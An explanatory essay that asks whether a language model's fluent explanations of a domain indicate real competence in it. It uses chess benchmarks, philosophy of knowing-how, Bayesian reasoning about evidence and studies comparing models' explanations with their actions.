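# Does fluency in explaining a domain indicate competence in it for large language models?

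## The question and the concepts it needs

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, and most of them will explain almost any subject on request, such as a chess opening, an idea from game theory, or how to forecast an election. People's skill at explaining something tends to go with their skill at doing it, at least loosely, so listeners take a good explanation as a sign of skill. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) says this habit assumes that effective action and correct explanation rise and fall together, and that a coherent explanation reliably signals both. Whether these assumptions hold for language models is an empirical question, and the evidence has shifted as the models have improved.

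An early and much cruder form of the worry dates from December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. In *On Board Vision, Hollow Words, and the End of the World*, a Facebook post later reposted on the forum LessWrong, Marcello asked ChatGPT for the record of an imaginary game between Garry Kasparov and Hikaru Nakamura. The prompt gave only the players' names and each side's first move, to elicit a list of moves instead of commentary. The opening looked normal, but on move 10 Black put a bishop on g4, where a white pawn on h3 could take it. White had still not taken it by Black's 14th move, which was illegal because it moved a pawn from f7 to f5 and exposed the black king to a white bishop on c4.

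Marcello called the missing ability "board vision", which means being able to picture concretely how things stand and how one's actions would change them. According to the post, a language model without it produces "hollow words", with no picture of the world behind them except what the model can get from patterns in its training text.

This description of chess play is now out of date. On the leaderboard *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* in November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon played at about the level of a strong club player. Its moves were legal at the first attempt 99.8% of the time, compared with 47.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from the family behind the original ChatGPT.

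The post's other example holds up better. ChatGPT wrote a story in which a goose named Harold fails to prevent the end of the world, but the last paragraph mentions people who later heard about his bravery. A reader pasted the story back in, told ChatGPT that the last paragraph contained a continuity error, and got a correct account of the error. Another reader objected that the prompt had revealed both that there was an error and where it was, and that ChatGPT would also invent an inconsistency in a story that had none. ChatGPT did explain a mistake that it had just made, and "dissociation" here means such a gap between explaining and performing, in either direction. But the second reader's objection shows that the correct explanation was weaker evidence of ability than it looked.

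### How a language model comes to write about chess

Developers first train the model on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. The model takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token probability *p*, its loss on the token is −log *p*. The average loss over many tokens is the cross-entropy loss, and the exponential of that average is the perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it had ten equally likely tokens to choose from.

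This stage is pre-training, and a great deal comes out of it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, writing as OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the many other methods in modern AI as mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that this one process produces. For chess, the relevant fact is that the training text contains both game records and prose about games, and the loss works the same way on each. A token of commentary counts as correct if the commentator wrote it. No step of the calculation consults a board. (It doesn't follow that the model learns nothing about the board, since knowing where the pieces are would help it to predict both.)

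After pre-training, a model can continue text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Post-training makes it something people can talk to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples, such as good replies to questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward outputs that people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, they reward correct answers on tasks like mathematics and programming, where correctness doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the prose.

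A reasoning model is one that developers have trained to write out a long "chain of thought" before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates the difference with answers, adapted from real ones, to a riddle: what is dark in the morning light, lives up high until ground, and sits dry until drowned? The system without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and defended this line by line, saying that the cube looks dark inside a cup of coffee, people keep it in a high cupboard, and it stays dry until someone drops it in the tea. The reasoning system compared how well a pencil, coffee beans and a candle fitted the riddle, and chose the coffee bean. One riddle can't show how often this happens. But the sugar-cube answer is numbered and tidy, with a cheerful, self-congratulatory tone, and a reader who didn't already know the solution would find little in the writing to object to.

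### Fluency, accuracy, performance, competence

A model could offer this comment on the position just before the illegal move in the ChatGPT game: "The knight on h5 already guards f4, so Black can push the pawn to f5 at once, with the rook on f8 behind it."

The *fluency* of a text is how clear, grammatical and well organised it is, whether or not it is true. The sentence is fluent, and it sounds like a line from a chess book.

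*Explanation accuracy* is the share of an explanation's checkable claims that are true. The sentence makes three such claims, and only one is true. The knight is on h5 and guards f4, as claimed. But the pawn can't move to f5, because that would expose the king to the bishop on c4, and there is no rook on f8, because Black moved it to e8 five moves earlier. Checking these claims requires the *board state* (which piece stands on which square and whose turn it is) and can't be done from the sentence alone.

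*Performance* is what a system does on a task under stated conditions. If someone asks the same model for a move in this position, it may play f5 or a sensible move unrelated to its comment, and we can't tell which from the comment.

The "stated conditions" matter more than they may seem to. Researchers call the setup around a test its *harness*, which covers the prompt, any tools, the format for moves, and the rules on retries. Marcello asked for an entire game record in a single request, without showing the model a board. Readers of the post argued over whether this was fair. One compared it to blindfold chess at the speed of typing, which is extremely hard for people. Another answered that trained players manage whole blindfold games with about a minute each on the clock. On the 2026 leaderboard, the model receives the current position and the move history at every turn, and gets one retry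 after an illegal move. Even with this help, GPT-3.5 Turbo failed on more than half of its first attempts, so easier test conditions don't fully explain the improvement since 2022.

*Competence* is the underlying ability, which should carry over to new cases. Performance can overstate it, as when a model reproduces a memorised opening, or understate it. Another post, *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, describes a game against ChatGPT-3.5 in which the author used a special prompt and deliberately played a bizarre opening so that remembered games would not help. ChatGPT still followed the rules and gave checkmate on move 19. The author took this as proof that the model fully understands the rules and has an internal representation of the board. One game seems too little evidence for that, and because the author was playing badly on purpose, it is almost no evidence of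 how strong a player ChatGPT is. It does show that an illegal move under one prompt is poor evidence that a model cannot play legally under any prompt.

Chacón Sartori draws similar distinctions using different terms. "Coherence" is the internal consistency of a chain of reasoning, "grounding" is its correspondence with how things actually work, and "pragmatic competence" is whether the chosen actions improve outcomes. Grounding is close to explanation accuracy, and pragmatic competence, despite its name, is closer to performance as defined above. Coherence differs from fluency, since a passage can read well and still contradict itself. Chacón Sartori also connects grounding to what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called knowing that something is so, and pragmatic competence to what he called knowing how to do something. A system that has one does not necessarily have the other.

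### Why chess is a convenient test

Chess is a useful test case because so little about it is open to dispute, although Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a test by a research group that tracks AI progress, acknowledges that the game's broader significance is low. The rules are exact, and anyone with a board can spot an illegal move. A chess engine, a program such as Stockfish that plays far above human level, can grade every legal one. Models can also learn from an enormous literature of chess commentary, so they can easily produce fluent prose about the game, and that prose may not match how well they play.

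New positions are also easy to generate, which helps prevent models from relying on memorised answers. To make its puzzles, Epoch AI had a program play the first six moves of each game at random, then had Stockfish continue at a randomly chosen strength. Stockfish at full strength then searched the finished games for positions with a single best move that the player had missed, and a filter removed those where the best move was an obvious capture. The model gets the position as a line of text and scores only if its move matches the answer exactly.

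That is a strict standard. Five human players each tried about 20 puzzles. The best two, one of whom had a US Chess Federation rating of 2400, found 75% of the moves. So a model could miss a quarter of the puzzles and still be a very good player.

Testing models on whole games avoids the need for fixed positions. *LLM Chess* (2025), which tested more than 50 models, argues for using chess partly because the test doesn't depend on a set of positions that might appear in training data, and because researchers can use stronger opponents as models improve.

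Results from whole games usually come as an *Elo rating*, a number for playing strength named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, A's expected score per game is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Take a player rated 1800 against one rated 1600. The exponent is −200/400 = −0.5, and 10 to the power −0.5 is about 0.316, so the expected score is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. Over 100 games that means some 76 points, which could be 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws. The formula doesn't distinguish between them.

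The formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would change no prediction. A rating is therefore meaningful only within the pool of players that produced it. For example, OpenAI's o3 reached 758 in *LLM Chess*, at its low reasoning setting, and 1334 on the Lichess-based leaderboard, which uses Glicko-2, a refinement of Elo that also tracks uncertainty. The difference between these two ratings is not meaningful because the opponents and the harness were different, and perhaps the reasoning setting as well.

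### Three versions of the question

"Does fluency in explaining indicate competence?" can mean several things, and it is possible to answer yes to one and no to another.

One version of the question is whether models that explain better also perform better. This matters to someone choosing which model to use. Another is whether a single model performs better on the items it explains better, such as particular chess positions or forecasting questions. This matters to someone deciding whether to follow a particular piece of a model's advice.

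Explanations can indicate which of two models plays better without indicating which of a model's moves are right. In an invented example, two models are given the same 100 positions. The stronger explains 80 correctly and finds the best move in 50, while the weaker explains 40 correctly and finds the best move in 20. Ranking the models by their explanations therefore also ranks them by their play. But suppose the stronger model found the best move in 40 of the 80 positions it explained correctly and in 10 of the 20 it explained incorrectly. Its success rate is 50% in both groups, so knowing that it explained a position correctly would not help a user judge whether it found the best move.

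The remaining version of the question is whether a model's fluent explanation of chess justifies trusting its play. A reader who doesn't know chess usually can't measure the explanation's accuracy and can perceive only its fluency, often in a single sample. The useful quantity is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that 98% of strong players and 95% of weak ones would produce a polished explanation. The ratio is then 98/95, or about 1.03, so a polished explanation should hardly change anyone's mind. The trust question needs its own evidence because, even if accuracy tracked performance closely across models, fluency could still be worthless to a reader who can't tell an accurate explanation from an inaccurate one.

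All three versions concern explanations of a domain, not a model's explanations of its own inner workings, though the two often appear in the same paragraph. "The pawn on f7 cannot move, because the bishop on c4 would then attack the king" is a claim about the position, and anyone can check it on a board. "I rejected f5 because I noticed the bishop" is a claim about the process that produced the move, so checking it requires evidence about what happened inside the model. Either claim can be true without the other. A reasoning model's chain of thought contains many claims about the position and also reads like a record of how the model arrived at its move, though it may not be an accurate one.

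## Why explaining and doing might go together or come apart

### Skill and explanation in people

Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent, rather like the ChatGPT of 2022, memorises them all and recites them correctly on demand, but may still play badly because he can't apply them.

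Ryle argued that the player's failure can't be explained just by saying he hasn't absorbed the maxims. Even if the right maxim came to mind at the right moment, he would still have to see that it applied and how to apply it. If seeing this were just a matter of knowing another truth, he would have to apply that truth as well, and so on without end. Ryle illustrated the same problem with an example borrowed from Lewis Carroll, in which a pupil accepts the premises of an argument but can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds a premise, that if the others are true then so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts this too and recites it with the rest, but still can't see that the conclusion follows.

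Philosophers still disagree about how to reconstruct this regress, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*. One version assumes that nobody can use a piece of knowledge without first contemplating it, which intellectualists, who hold that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, can deny. But the example of the player who can recite but can't play holds whichever side is right. A well-known example from the later debate is a ski instructor who knows how to perform a complicated stunt but can't do it herself. Her explanation is good evidence that she knows how the stunt works, but rather weak evidence that she could land it.

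Skill without explanation is just as familiar. Polanyi pointed out in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that a cyclist may ride perfectly well with an entirely wrong idea of how he keeps his balance. He also cites an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McLeary flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked which they were. Medical diagnosis is partly like this, since a textbook list of symptoms is useless to students until they have learned to apply it at the bedside.

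Some philosophers nevertheless tie explanation closely to understanding. Sullivan, in *Understanding*, reports considerable agreement that understanding why something is so partly consists in being able to construct explanations, draw conclusions and answer questions. Alison Hills, whose papers include "Understanding Why", is a prominent defender of this kind of view. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* describes the moral version of Hills's view as a set of abilities to give and follow moral explanations and to draw moral conclusions, and argues that this account is too narrow, partly because it leaves out first-hand experience. The requirement to draw conclusions is demanding. Someone who has only memorized the explanation of a chess move will probably get stuck when asked what would happen if the bishop stood one square to the left.

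If Hills is right, being able to explain something well is part of understanding it, provided the other abilities are also present. But understanding chess doesn't by itself show that someone plays it well. Sullivan accepts that the abilities belong to understanding but denies that they are practical know-how, and classes them with the cognitive abilities found in ordinary knowledge of facts. On that view, a person could understand a chess position thoroughly and explain it, and we still wouldn't know how well they play.

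### How far an explanation should move a listener

People still use explanations as evidence of skill, and usually they are right to. The likelihood ratio shows why, and also why the habit may fail with models. Write $C$ for "this speaker is competent" and $E$ for "this speaker gave a fluent explanation". Bayes' theorem, in its odds form, is

$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(\text{not } C \mid E)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)}$$

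The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of competent people and 10% of incompetent people can explain a subject fluently. The ratio is 80/10 = 8. A listener who starts at even odds that a speaker is competent ends at 8 to 1 after hearing a fluent explanation, a probability of 8/9, or about 89%.

Suppose that 99% of competent models and 95% of incompetent ones produce a fluent explanation. The likelihood ratio is 99/95, or about 1.04, so hearing a fluent explanation raises the listener's probability that the model is competent from 50% to 51%.

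Fluent explanation is weaker evidence of competence in a language model than in a person, almost entirely because a model is more likely to explain well without being competent. Few people can bluff at length, and someone who has read enough about chess to sound convincing has probably played a good deal of it, whereas a model can have read the books without having played.

Asking for more explanations hardly helps. If ten fluent explanations were independent pieces of evidence, their ratios would multiply to about 1.5, and the listener's probability would rise from 50% to 60%. The true figure is lower because a model that writes smoothly about one opening will write smoothly about the next. A clumsy explanation would be more informative, but rare. With these figures, 1% of competent models and 5% of incompetent ones produce one, or about 3% overall, and it should lower the listener's probability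 from 50% to about 17%.

The philosopher Carl Hempel warned that a poor explanation can clear up a listener's confusion and leave them feeling that they have understood, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) recounts.

### The case for separation

Is the invented 95% at all realistic? Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, give a reason to think that it is roughly the right shape. They distinguish *formal linguistic competence*, which is getting the form of a language right, from *functional linguistic competence*, which is using language to do things in the world. The functional kind draws on reasoning, knowledge of facts, social understanding, and keeping track of a situation as it changes. ("Competence" here names a type of ability, and isn't a contrast with performance.)

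Language models gained formal competence early, and it then levelled off. Mahowald and colleagues show several generations of models completing the phrase "The meaning of life is". A recurrent network from the 2010s produced an ungrammatical string of words about "the ancient human reproduction". GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences that made only partial sense, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 wrote text that could pass for a person's. A reader could once have learned something from good grammar about which of these systems they were reading, but can learn almost nothing from it now that practically every model writes grammatically.

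Mahowald and colleagues call inferring sound thinking from fluent text the "good at language -> good at thought" fallacy, and their evidence against it comes mostly from research on people. Brain imaging shows a network of areas that responds when people read, hear or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow logic or read computer code. People with severe aphasia, who have lost nearly all of their language, can still play chess and reason about cause and effect. People with semantic dementia, by contrast, keep the ability to speak but lose ordinary knowledge, such as that pumpkins are usually orange.

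It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models, which need not share the brain's layout. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) tested five models on five formal tasks and five functional ones. For each task, they looked for the *circuit*, the smallest part of the network that can still do the task when researchers disrupt the rest. One formal task tested subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The keys on the cabinet".

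If the models had something like the brain's language network, the formal circuits should overlap heavily with one another and barely at all with the functional ones. They did barely overlap with the functional ones, but they barely overlapped with one another either. A second measure was kinder to the hypothesis: when Hanna and colleagues made one task's circuit attempt another task, formal circuits did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones. That is some separation, and much less than a distinct language organ. (The brain findings are themselves in dispute, partly over how heavily they lean on imaging.)

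The failures that Mahowald and colleagues listed for models are now dated. They reported that GPT-3 struggled to add three-digit numbers, but Hanna and colleagues wrote in 2025 that post-training had markedly improved reasoning. Even with perfect evidence, the formal–functional distinction could prove only so much here, because it separates fluency from everything else. An *accurate* comment on a chess position requires functional competence, because the writer has to know where the pieces are. The distinction therefore explains how a model could write polished nonsense, but not how it could explain a position correctly and then choose a bad move.

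The better argument for expecting a model to explain a domain well but perform poorly in it is that text leaves out much of the work behind a decision. A chess annotator prints the move, a reason, and perhaps one variation, but usually omits the twenty lines that the player looked at and rejected. A model trained on such text therefore gets the results of searching far more often than the searching itself. Test conditions can widen the gap. A model that must name a move immediately has very little computation in which to search, and theoretical work suggests that a transformer, the usual design for language models, can't solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass. The same model writing a paragraph of commentary gets another pass for every token. Reasoning models close some of the gap by writing out their working before they move.

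### The case for connection

The best argument that explaining and doing go together also starts from the training process. Competent chess commentators mostly write true things about the position in front of them, and the model learns to predict what they write. It can predict stock phrases such as "White has a small advantage" from other commentary. But it is much harder to predict "The knight can't move, because the rook would then take the queen", written about a game that nobody has annotated before, without some grasp of where the pieces stand. Given enough sentences like that, learning some chess becomes an efficient way to predict chess writing.

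*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) makes this more exact with an argument about storage. Choi starts from John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. People can ask in Chinese for the product of any two numbers. There are infinitely many such questions, so no finite rulebook can list the answers, and it must contain a method of multiplying. Listing the answers is also impractical for large finite domains. A table with one reply to every possible 100-word conversation, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words, would need $10{,}000^{100} = 10^{400}$ entries, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe.

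Choi defines a system as *memorising* if its description has to get longer as the number of its independent outputs grows, and as *knowing* a domain if its description stays the same length while the number of its correct outputs grows without limit.

This rules out pure recitation for anything that answers new questions correctly. It is less decisive for an ordinary conversation with a model, because the questions people ask about chess are a tiny, repetitive part of the $10^{400}$, and memory could cover many of them. Chess on the usual board is also finite, whereas Choi treats board size as the quantity that grows. Hardly anyone wants a model to annotate a game on a 20-by-20 board, so in practice only the storage version applies.

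More seriously, a general method for explaining chess positions need not be a method for choosing moves. A system that reliably worked out which squares each piece attacks could make many true and original remarks about a position without looking three moves ahead, and it could still lose to any player who looked that far ahead.

Even so, the argument suggests that readers can judge a model's competence by looking for correct claims that a weak player would probably get wrong. Suppose someone asks about a tactical detail in a newly generated chess position, and (again inventing the figures) 60% of models that play well get it right, against 5% of those that play badly. The ratio is 12, so a correct answer raises the probability that the model plays well from 50% to 92%. Bluffing is then difficult, as it is for people. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because an explanation made up of safe remarks,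 such as that both sides have castled and material is level, may be entirely accurate and still have a ratio close to 1.

Mahowald and colleagues don't deny any of this. They grant that so much human knowledge is expressed in language that a model trained only on language could, in principle, acquire much of functional competence. The two cases therefore differ mainly on how much of the domain a given model has had to learn in order to write as it does, and how much of that it can use when it acts.

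### What a single failure proves

If a model explains a chess position correctly and then blunders, its defenders can point out that strong players blunder too. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance into linguistics in 1965, and *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) applies it to language models. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet some standard of success under ideal conditions, so a nervous student can be competent and still fail an exam.

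They describe three sorts of interference that could make a competent model fail. One is that the task may demand something irrelevant to the ability being tested. For example, when researchers asked models which is the better sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", the models often did worse than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences. Those models followed the grammatical rule better than they could report it, so they are more like Polanyi's cyclist than Ryle's chess player.

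A model may also have too little computation to answer correctly. Huginn-0125 is an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing a variable number of times before answering. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars and then had to get larger jars "because the ____ were too big". After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks". Finally, one mechanism can interfere with another. Small networks trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) can contain a general method while memorised answers still cause errors on new sums.

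Such excuses can be valid. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that a failure should lower our confidence that a model has some ability unless another explanation of the failure, compatible with the ability, is at least as good. Their example is a model that miscounts the letter r in "strawberry". The model may receive the word as the pieces "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters, so the mistake resembles poor eyesight more than poor reasoning. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) also warns against expecting near-perfect accuracy from models while ignoring people's mistakes.

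A claim of competence under "ideal conditions" can't be tested if a defender may decide what was wrong with the conditions after seeing the result, because no failure will then count against it. A dispute over letter puzzles shows how easily this can happen. Given that ABC changes to ABE, the puzzle asks how MNO should change. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse when they scrambled the alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which models do badly without tools. Millière and Rathkopf are sympathetic to the reply, but note that people also have to keep track of steps in the alphabet. It isn't obvious whether counting is a separate demand or part of the skill being tested, so a defender can choose whichever answer is convenient.

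In chess, the corresponding explanation for poor play is that a model understands the game but loses track of the pieces. If so, showing it the board should fix the problem, but it didn't for GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Lichess-based leaderboard. That model might still understand chess and play badly for some other reason, but that claim would also need to be testable.

Anyone who makes this defence should name the interfering factor before the test, remove it, and see whether performance recovers. Any help given to the model mustn't contain the answer, which one can check by giving the same help to a system known to lack the ability. Millière and Rathkopf think the most direct check is to look inside the model for the interference. They are equally cautious about success, since a model can be right for the wrong reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point, that neither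 passing nor failing a single test settles whether a model has a capacity, so someone who excuses a failure on these grounds can't treat one good explanation as proof of competence.

### Gaps in both directions

Chacón Sartori measured both explanation and action in two technical tasks and found a large gap between them in each, with explanation ahead in one and action ahead in the other. The published case study uses Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025.

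In one task, the model had to speed up a program by choosing among 12 pragmas, which tell the compiler how to turn source code into machine code. It could see only indirect hardware readings, such as how often the processor failed to find data in its fast memory. In the other task, it adjusted 24 settings that control how a neural network trains, and it could see the network's errors directly. Each trial ran for ten rounds. Chacón Sartori separately scored whether the model's action improved the result and whether its stated hypothesis matched the changes in the measurements.

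| | Compiler tuning | Training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that improved the result | 72% | 60% |
| Hypotheses that matched the measurements | 41% | 90% |
| Possible success rate after a correct hypothesis | 32–100% | 56–67% |
| Possible success rate after an incorrect hypothesis | 53–100% | 0–100% |

The top two rows are the published results. The bottom two are the limits implied by those results, assuming both scores cover the same rounds.

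On a compiler benchmark called jacobi-2d, the model proposed to reduce failed memory look-ups. The program ran at most 1.27% faster, but the failure rate stayed at about 22.17% throughout, so the speed-up must have come from something else. In the training task, the model correctly saw that a change of optimiser (the rule for updating the network's weights) had made training unstable. It responded by switching on gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, but the network's error on held-out data rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

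Chacón Sartori attributes the reversal to *observability*, meaning how much the available readings reveal about the real causes. If $\mathcal{C}$ stands for the causes and $\mathcal{O}$ for the readings, the gap between them is

$$\text{Gap} = 1 - \frac{I(\mathcal{O};\mathcal{C})}{H(\mathcal{C})}$$

where $H(\mathcal{C})$ is the uncertainty about the causes and $I(\mathcal{O};\mathcal{C})$ is how much of it the readings remove. At 0 the readings settle the matter, and at 1 they are no help. When the causes are hidden, on this theory, the model falls back on rules of thumb from its training text. These often work, though not for the reasons that the model gives. When the causes are visible it can read off the problem, but finding the remedy takes something more. The theory predicts that tasks of middling observability, such as tuning database queries, should show gaps somewhere in between.

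This is plausible, but two tasks can't establish it. The tasks also differ in how many actions are available and how much established folklore there is to draw on, and Chacón Sartori acknowledges that the experiment didn't vary observability by itself. Poor readings could also hide some correct explanations, but Chacón Sartori puts the uncertainty in the explanation scores at 10 to 15 points, which would not be enough to eliminate a 31-point gap.

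Chacón Sartori also makes a stronger claim that doesn't follow from these numbers, that coherence and grounding can be inversely related. The experiment enforced the same structure on every explanation, and the paper treats coherence as a constant, so the results can't show how coherence varies with grounding. We also can't tell from the averages whether rounds with a correct explanation were more likely to succeed. As the table shows, the compiler results are compatible with success every time the hypothesis was correct and only about half the time when it was wrong, which would make the explanations a very useful sign of success. They are also compatible with the reverse.

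Chacón Sartori also draws on the philosophical idea of *basing*, which holds that to know something, a person must believe it because of their evidence, not just have the evidence. Similarly, a system with real understanding would act as it does because of its explanation. According to Chacón Sartori, language models lack this connection, which makes them "the *anti-craftsman*", since a craftsman has a skill but can't put it into words, while a model produces words that aren't connected to what it does.

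The compiler case fits that description fairly well, but the gradient-clipping case is a poor fit because clipping is a standard response to the instability the model had diagnosed. The action seems to have followed from the explanation and failed anyway, as when a doctor diagnoses an illness correctly but prescribes a drug that doesn't work.

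## How well language models play chess

To tell whether a model's commentary overstates its chess ability, we first have to measure that ability. Measurements since 2023 have varied widely. In the earliest ones, oddly, the best player among OpenAI's models at the time was not a chat model.

### The completion model of 2023

OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in September 2023. It is a completion model, which continues the text it is given, whereas GPT-4 and the models behind ChatGPT are chat models, which reply to messages. Within days, Carlini (2023) tested it on chess in *Playing chess with large language models*. Carlini gave the model a game record that listed the moves so far in PGN, the usual notation for chess games, under a header that named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players. The natural continuation of this text was the next move.

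The completion model played at least a few thousand moves without an illegal one, and it beat Carlini, a casual player. GPT-4 made a few illegal moves in every full game against him. Mathieu Acher ran hundreds of games between GPT models and chess engines, and in *Debunking the Chessboard* he estimated the completion model's Elo rating at about 1750. A later correction to *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* gives 1800 to 2000, so about 1800 is a fair summary.

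These estimates come from different pools, but *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* has since put the completion model and its chat relatives into one:

| Player | Released | Rating | Moves legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 99.6% |
| Program that picks legal moves at random | – | 400 (fixed) | 100% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 6 | 86.9% |
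| GPT-4o | November 2024 version | −53 | 83.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | November 2022 | −500 | 47.8% |

The chat models have lower ratings than a program that plays random legal moves, probably in large part because a second illegal attempt at the same move loses the game. Still, GPT-4, the best conversationalist among the models in 2023, played chess much worse than another model available at the time.

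The completion model was continuing a text, so it played good moves only when the text made them likely. Carlini showed this with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings the king out on the second move. Black's best reply is to develop the pieces, but the model brought its own king out too, presumably because opponents of the Bongcloud often copy it.

A second experiment used puzzles from real games. Carlini gave the model positions with either their actual move histories or legal but absurd histories that ended in exactly the same position. In the absurd histories, players threw away queens for no reason. The model solved only half as many puzzles with these histories. Carlini suggests that it may have inferred that the players were weak and imitated them, or that the strange moves may have made it lose track of the pieces, but doesn't decide between the two. Either way, the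 rating of about 1750 reflects how well the model continues games that look serious more than how well it would handle a given position.

### Why the chat models played worse

In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight ran a wider comparison, playing each model against Stockfish at its lowest difficulty. Llama-3.2-3b, a small open model, lost all 50 of its games, according to Dataconomy (2024), and much larger models such as llama-3.1-70b and Qwen-2.5-72b did only slightly better. The exception was again gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Every model received the same query (Hackaday, *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models*, 2024), so different prompts don't explain the gap.

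Dynomight offered four possible explanations. Large models might learn chess in pre-training and lose it when developers train them to follow instructions. OpenAI might have trained this model on more chess games. Some transformer designs might suit chess better than others. Different kinds of training data might also compete, so that a model plays well only if chess makes up a large enough share of its data.

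A week later Dynomight had a partial explanation, which Willison (2024) summarises in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*. The chat format caused much of the poor play. Two changes to the prompt brought GPT-4o almost up to the level of the completion model. The first added three examples of a game position with a valid move in reply. The second had GPT-4o repeat all the moves so far before giving its own, which turns the task back into something like continuing a game record.

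The chat format is a believable explanation for the poor play, because performance recovered when Dynomight removed it. The help given to the model did not include answers, since the three examples concerned other positions and the list of moves was already in the prompt. Fine-tuning also supports this explanation, because GPT-3.5 Turbo learned chess much better from games in a single block of notation than from games split into alternating messages.

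The format can't fully explain the results, though, because at the time no other company's model had shown a talent for chess. Willison thinks the difference comes from the training data. OpenAI's pre-training data for GPT-4 included chess games in PGN, limited to games between players rated 1800 or higher. So GPT-4o probably learned a fair amount of chess from those games but shows little of it when users ask for moves in conversation.

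In 2024, Maxim Saplin tested language models against a program that picks at random among the legal moves. The models could ask for the board and a list of legal moves at any time. Saplin found that they could give "sound comments" on their moves and strategy, but they didn't win a single game. For comparison, random play as White beats random play as Black about one time in ten, and Stockfish beat the random program in every game, in 32 moves on average. Saplin did not measure the quality of the comments, but if that impression is right, the models talked about chess much better than they played it. Asking them to evaluate their options before moving made them do worse.

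### Reasoning models

Saplin's project became *LLM Chess*, published in December 2025 with academic co-authors. Its harness starts a new conversation for each move and leaves out the game's earlier moves. The model has ten turns to make its move, with three attempts at each turn. On each turn it can request the board, request the legal moves, or make a move. A model that runs out of turns or attempts loses, and a game that reaches 100 moves by each side is a draw.

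Each model first played 30 games as Black against the random mover. For the 44 models that got off the ground at all, the averages split sharply:

| Share of games | 15 reasoning models | 29 other models |
|---|---|---|
| Won by checkmate | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Drawn | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Lost by breaking the harness's rules | 24.4% | 71.9% |
| Lost by checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |

OpenAI's o3 won all 30 of its games at medium reasoning effort. GPT-4o, one of the two best non-reasoning models, drew 27 of its 30 games, which lasted an average of 195 half-moves out of a possible 200. It could follow the rules to the end of a game but usually failed to beat an opponent that wasn't trying to win. More than ten other models scored nothing.

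The quality of individual moves shows the same split between reasoning and non-reasoning models. LLM Chess counts a move as a blunder if it lowers the player's chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by 30 percentage points or more. GPT-4.1-mini, which isn't a reasoning model, blundered on 31.3% of its moves and chose Stockfish's top move on 4.1%. The reasoning model o4-mini, at medium effort, blundered on 4.2% and chose Stockfish's top move on 19.5%.

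The reasoning and non-reasoning models also differ in age and developer, which may explain some of the gap. Comparing the same model with and without reasoning is fairer. In the Lichess-based pool, GPT-5.2 is rated 1072 with high reasoning effort and 645 with reasoning off, each based on more than 60 games. With that difference, the reasoning version should score about 92% against the non-reasoning version.

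The best reasoning models then faced Komodo's Dragon, an engine whose adjustable strength levels roughly match chess.com ratings. These games gave o3 at low effort its rating of 758, compared with an average of 611 for people on the site. Playing Black, a 758 player should score about 46% against an opponent rated 750, but o3 scored 71.9% at that level and 3.0% against a level rated 1375. LLM Chess counts timeouts and other technical failures as losses, which could lower a rating even when the model plays well, though this may not explain every mismatch between o3's rating and its results.

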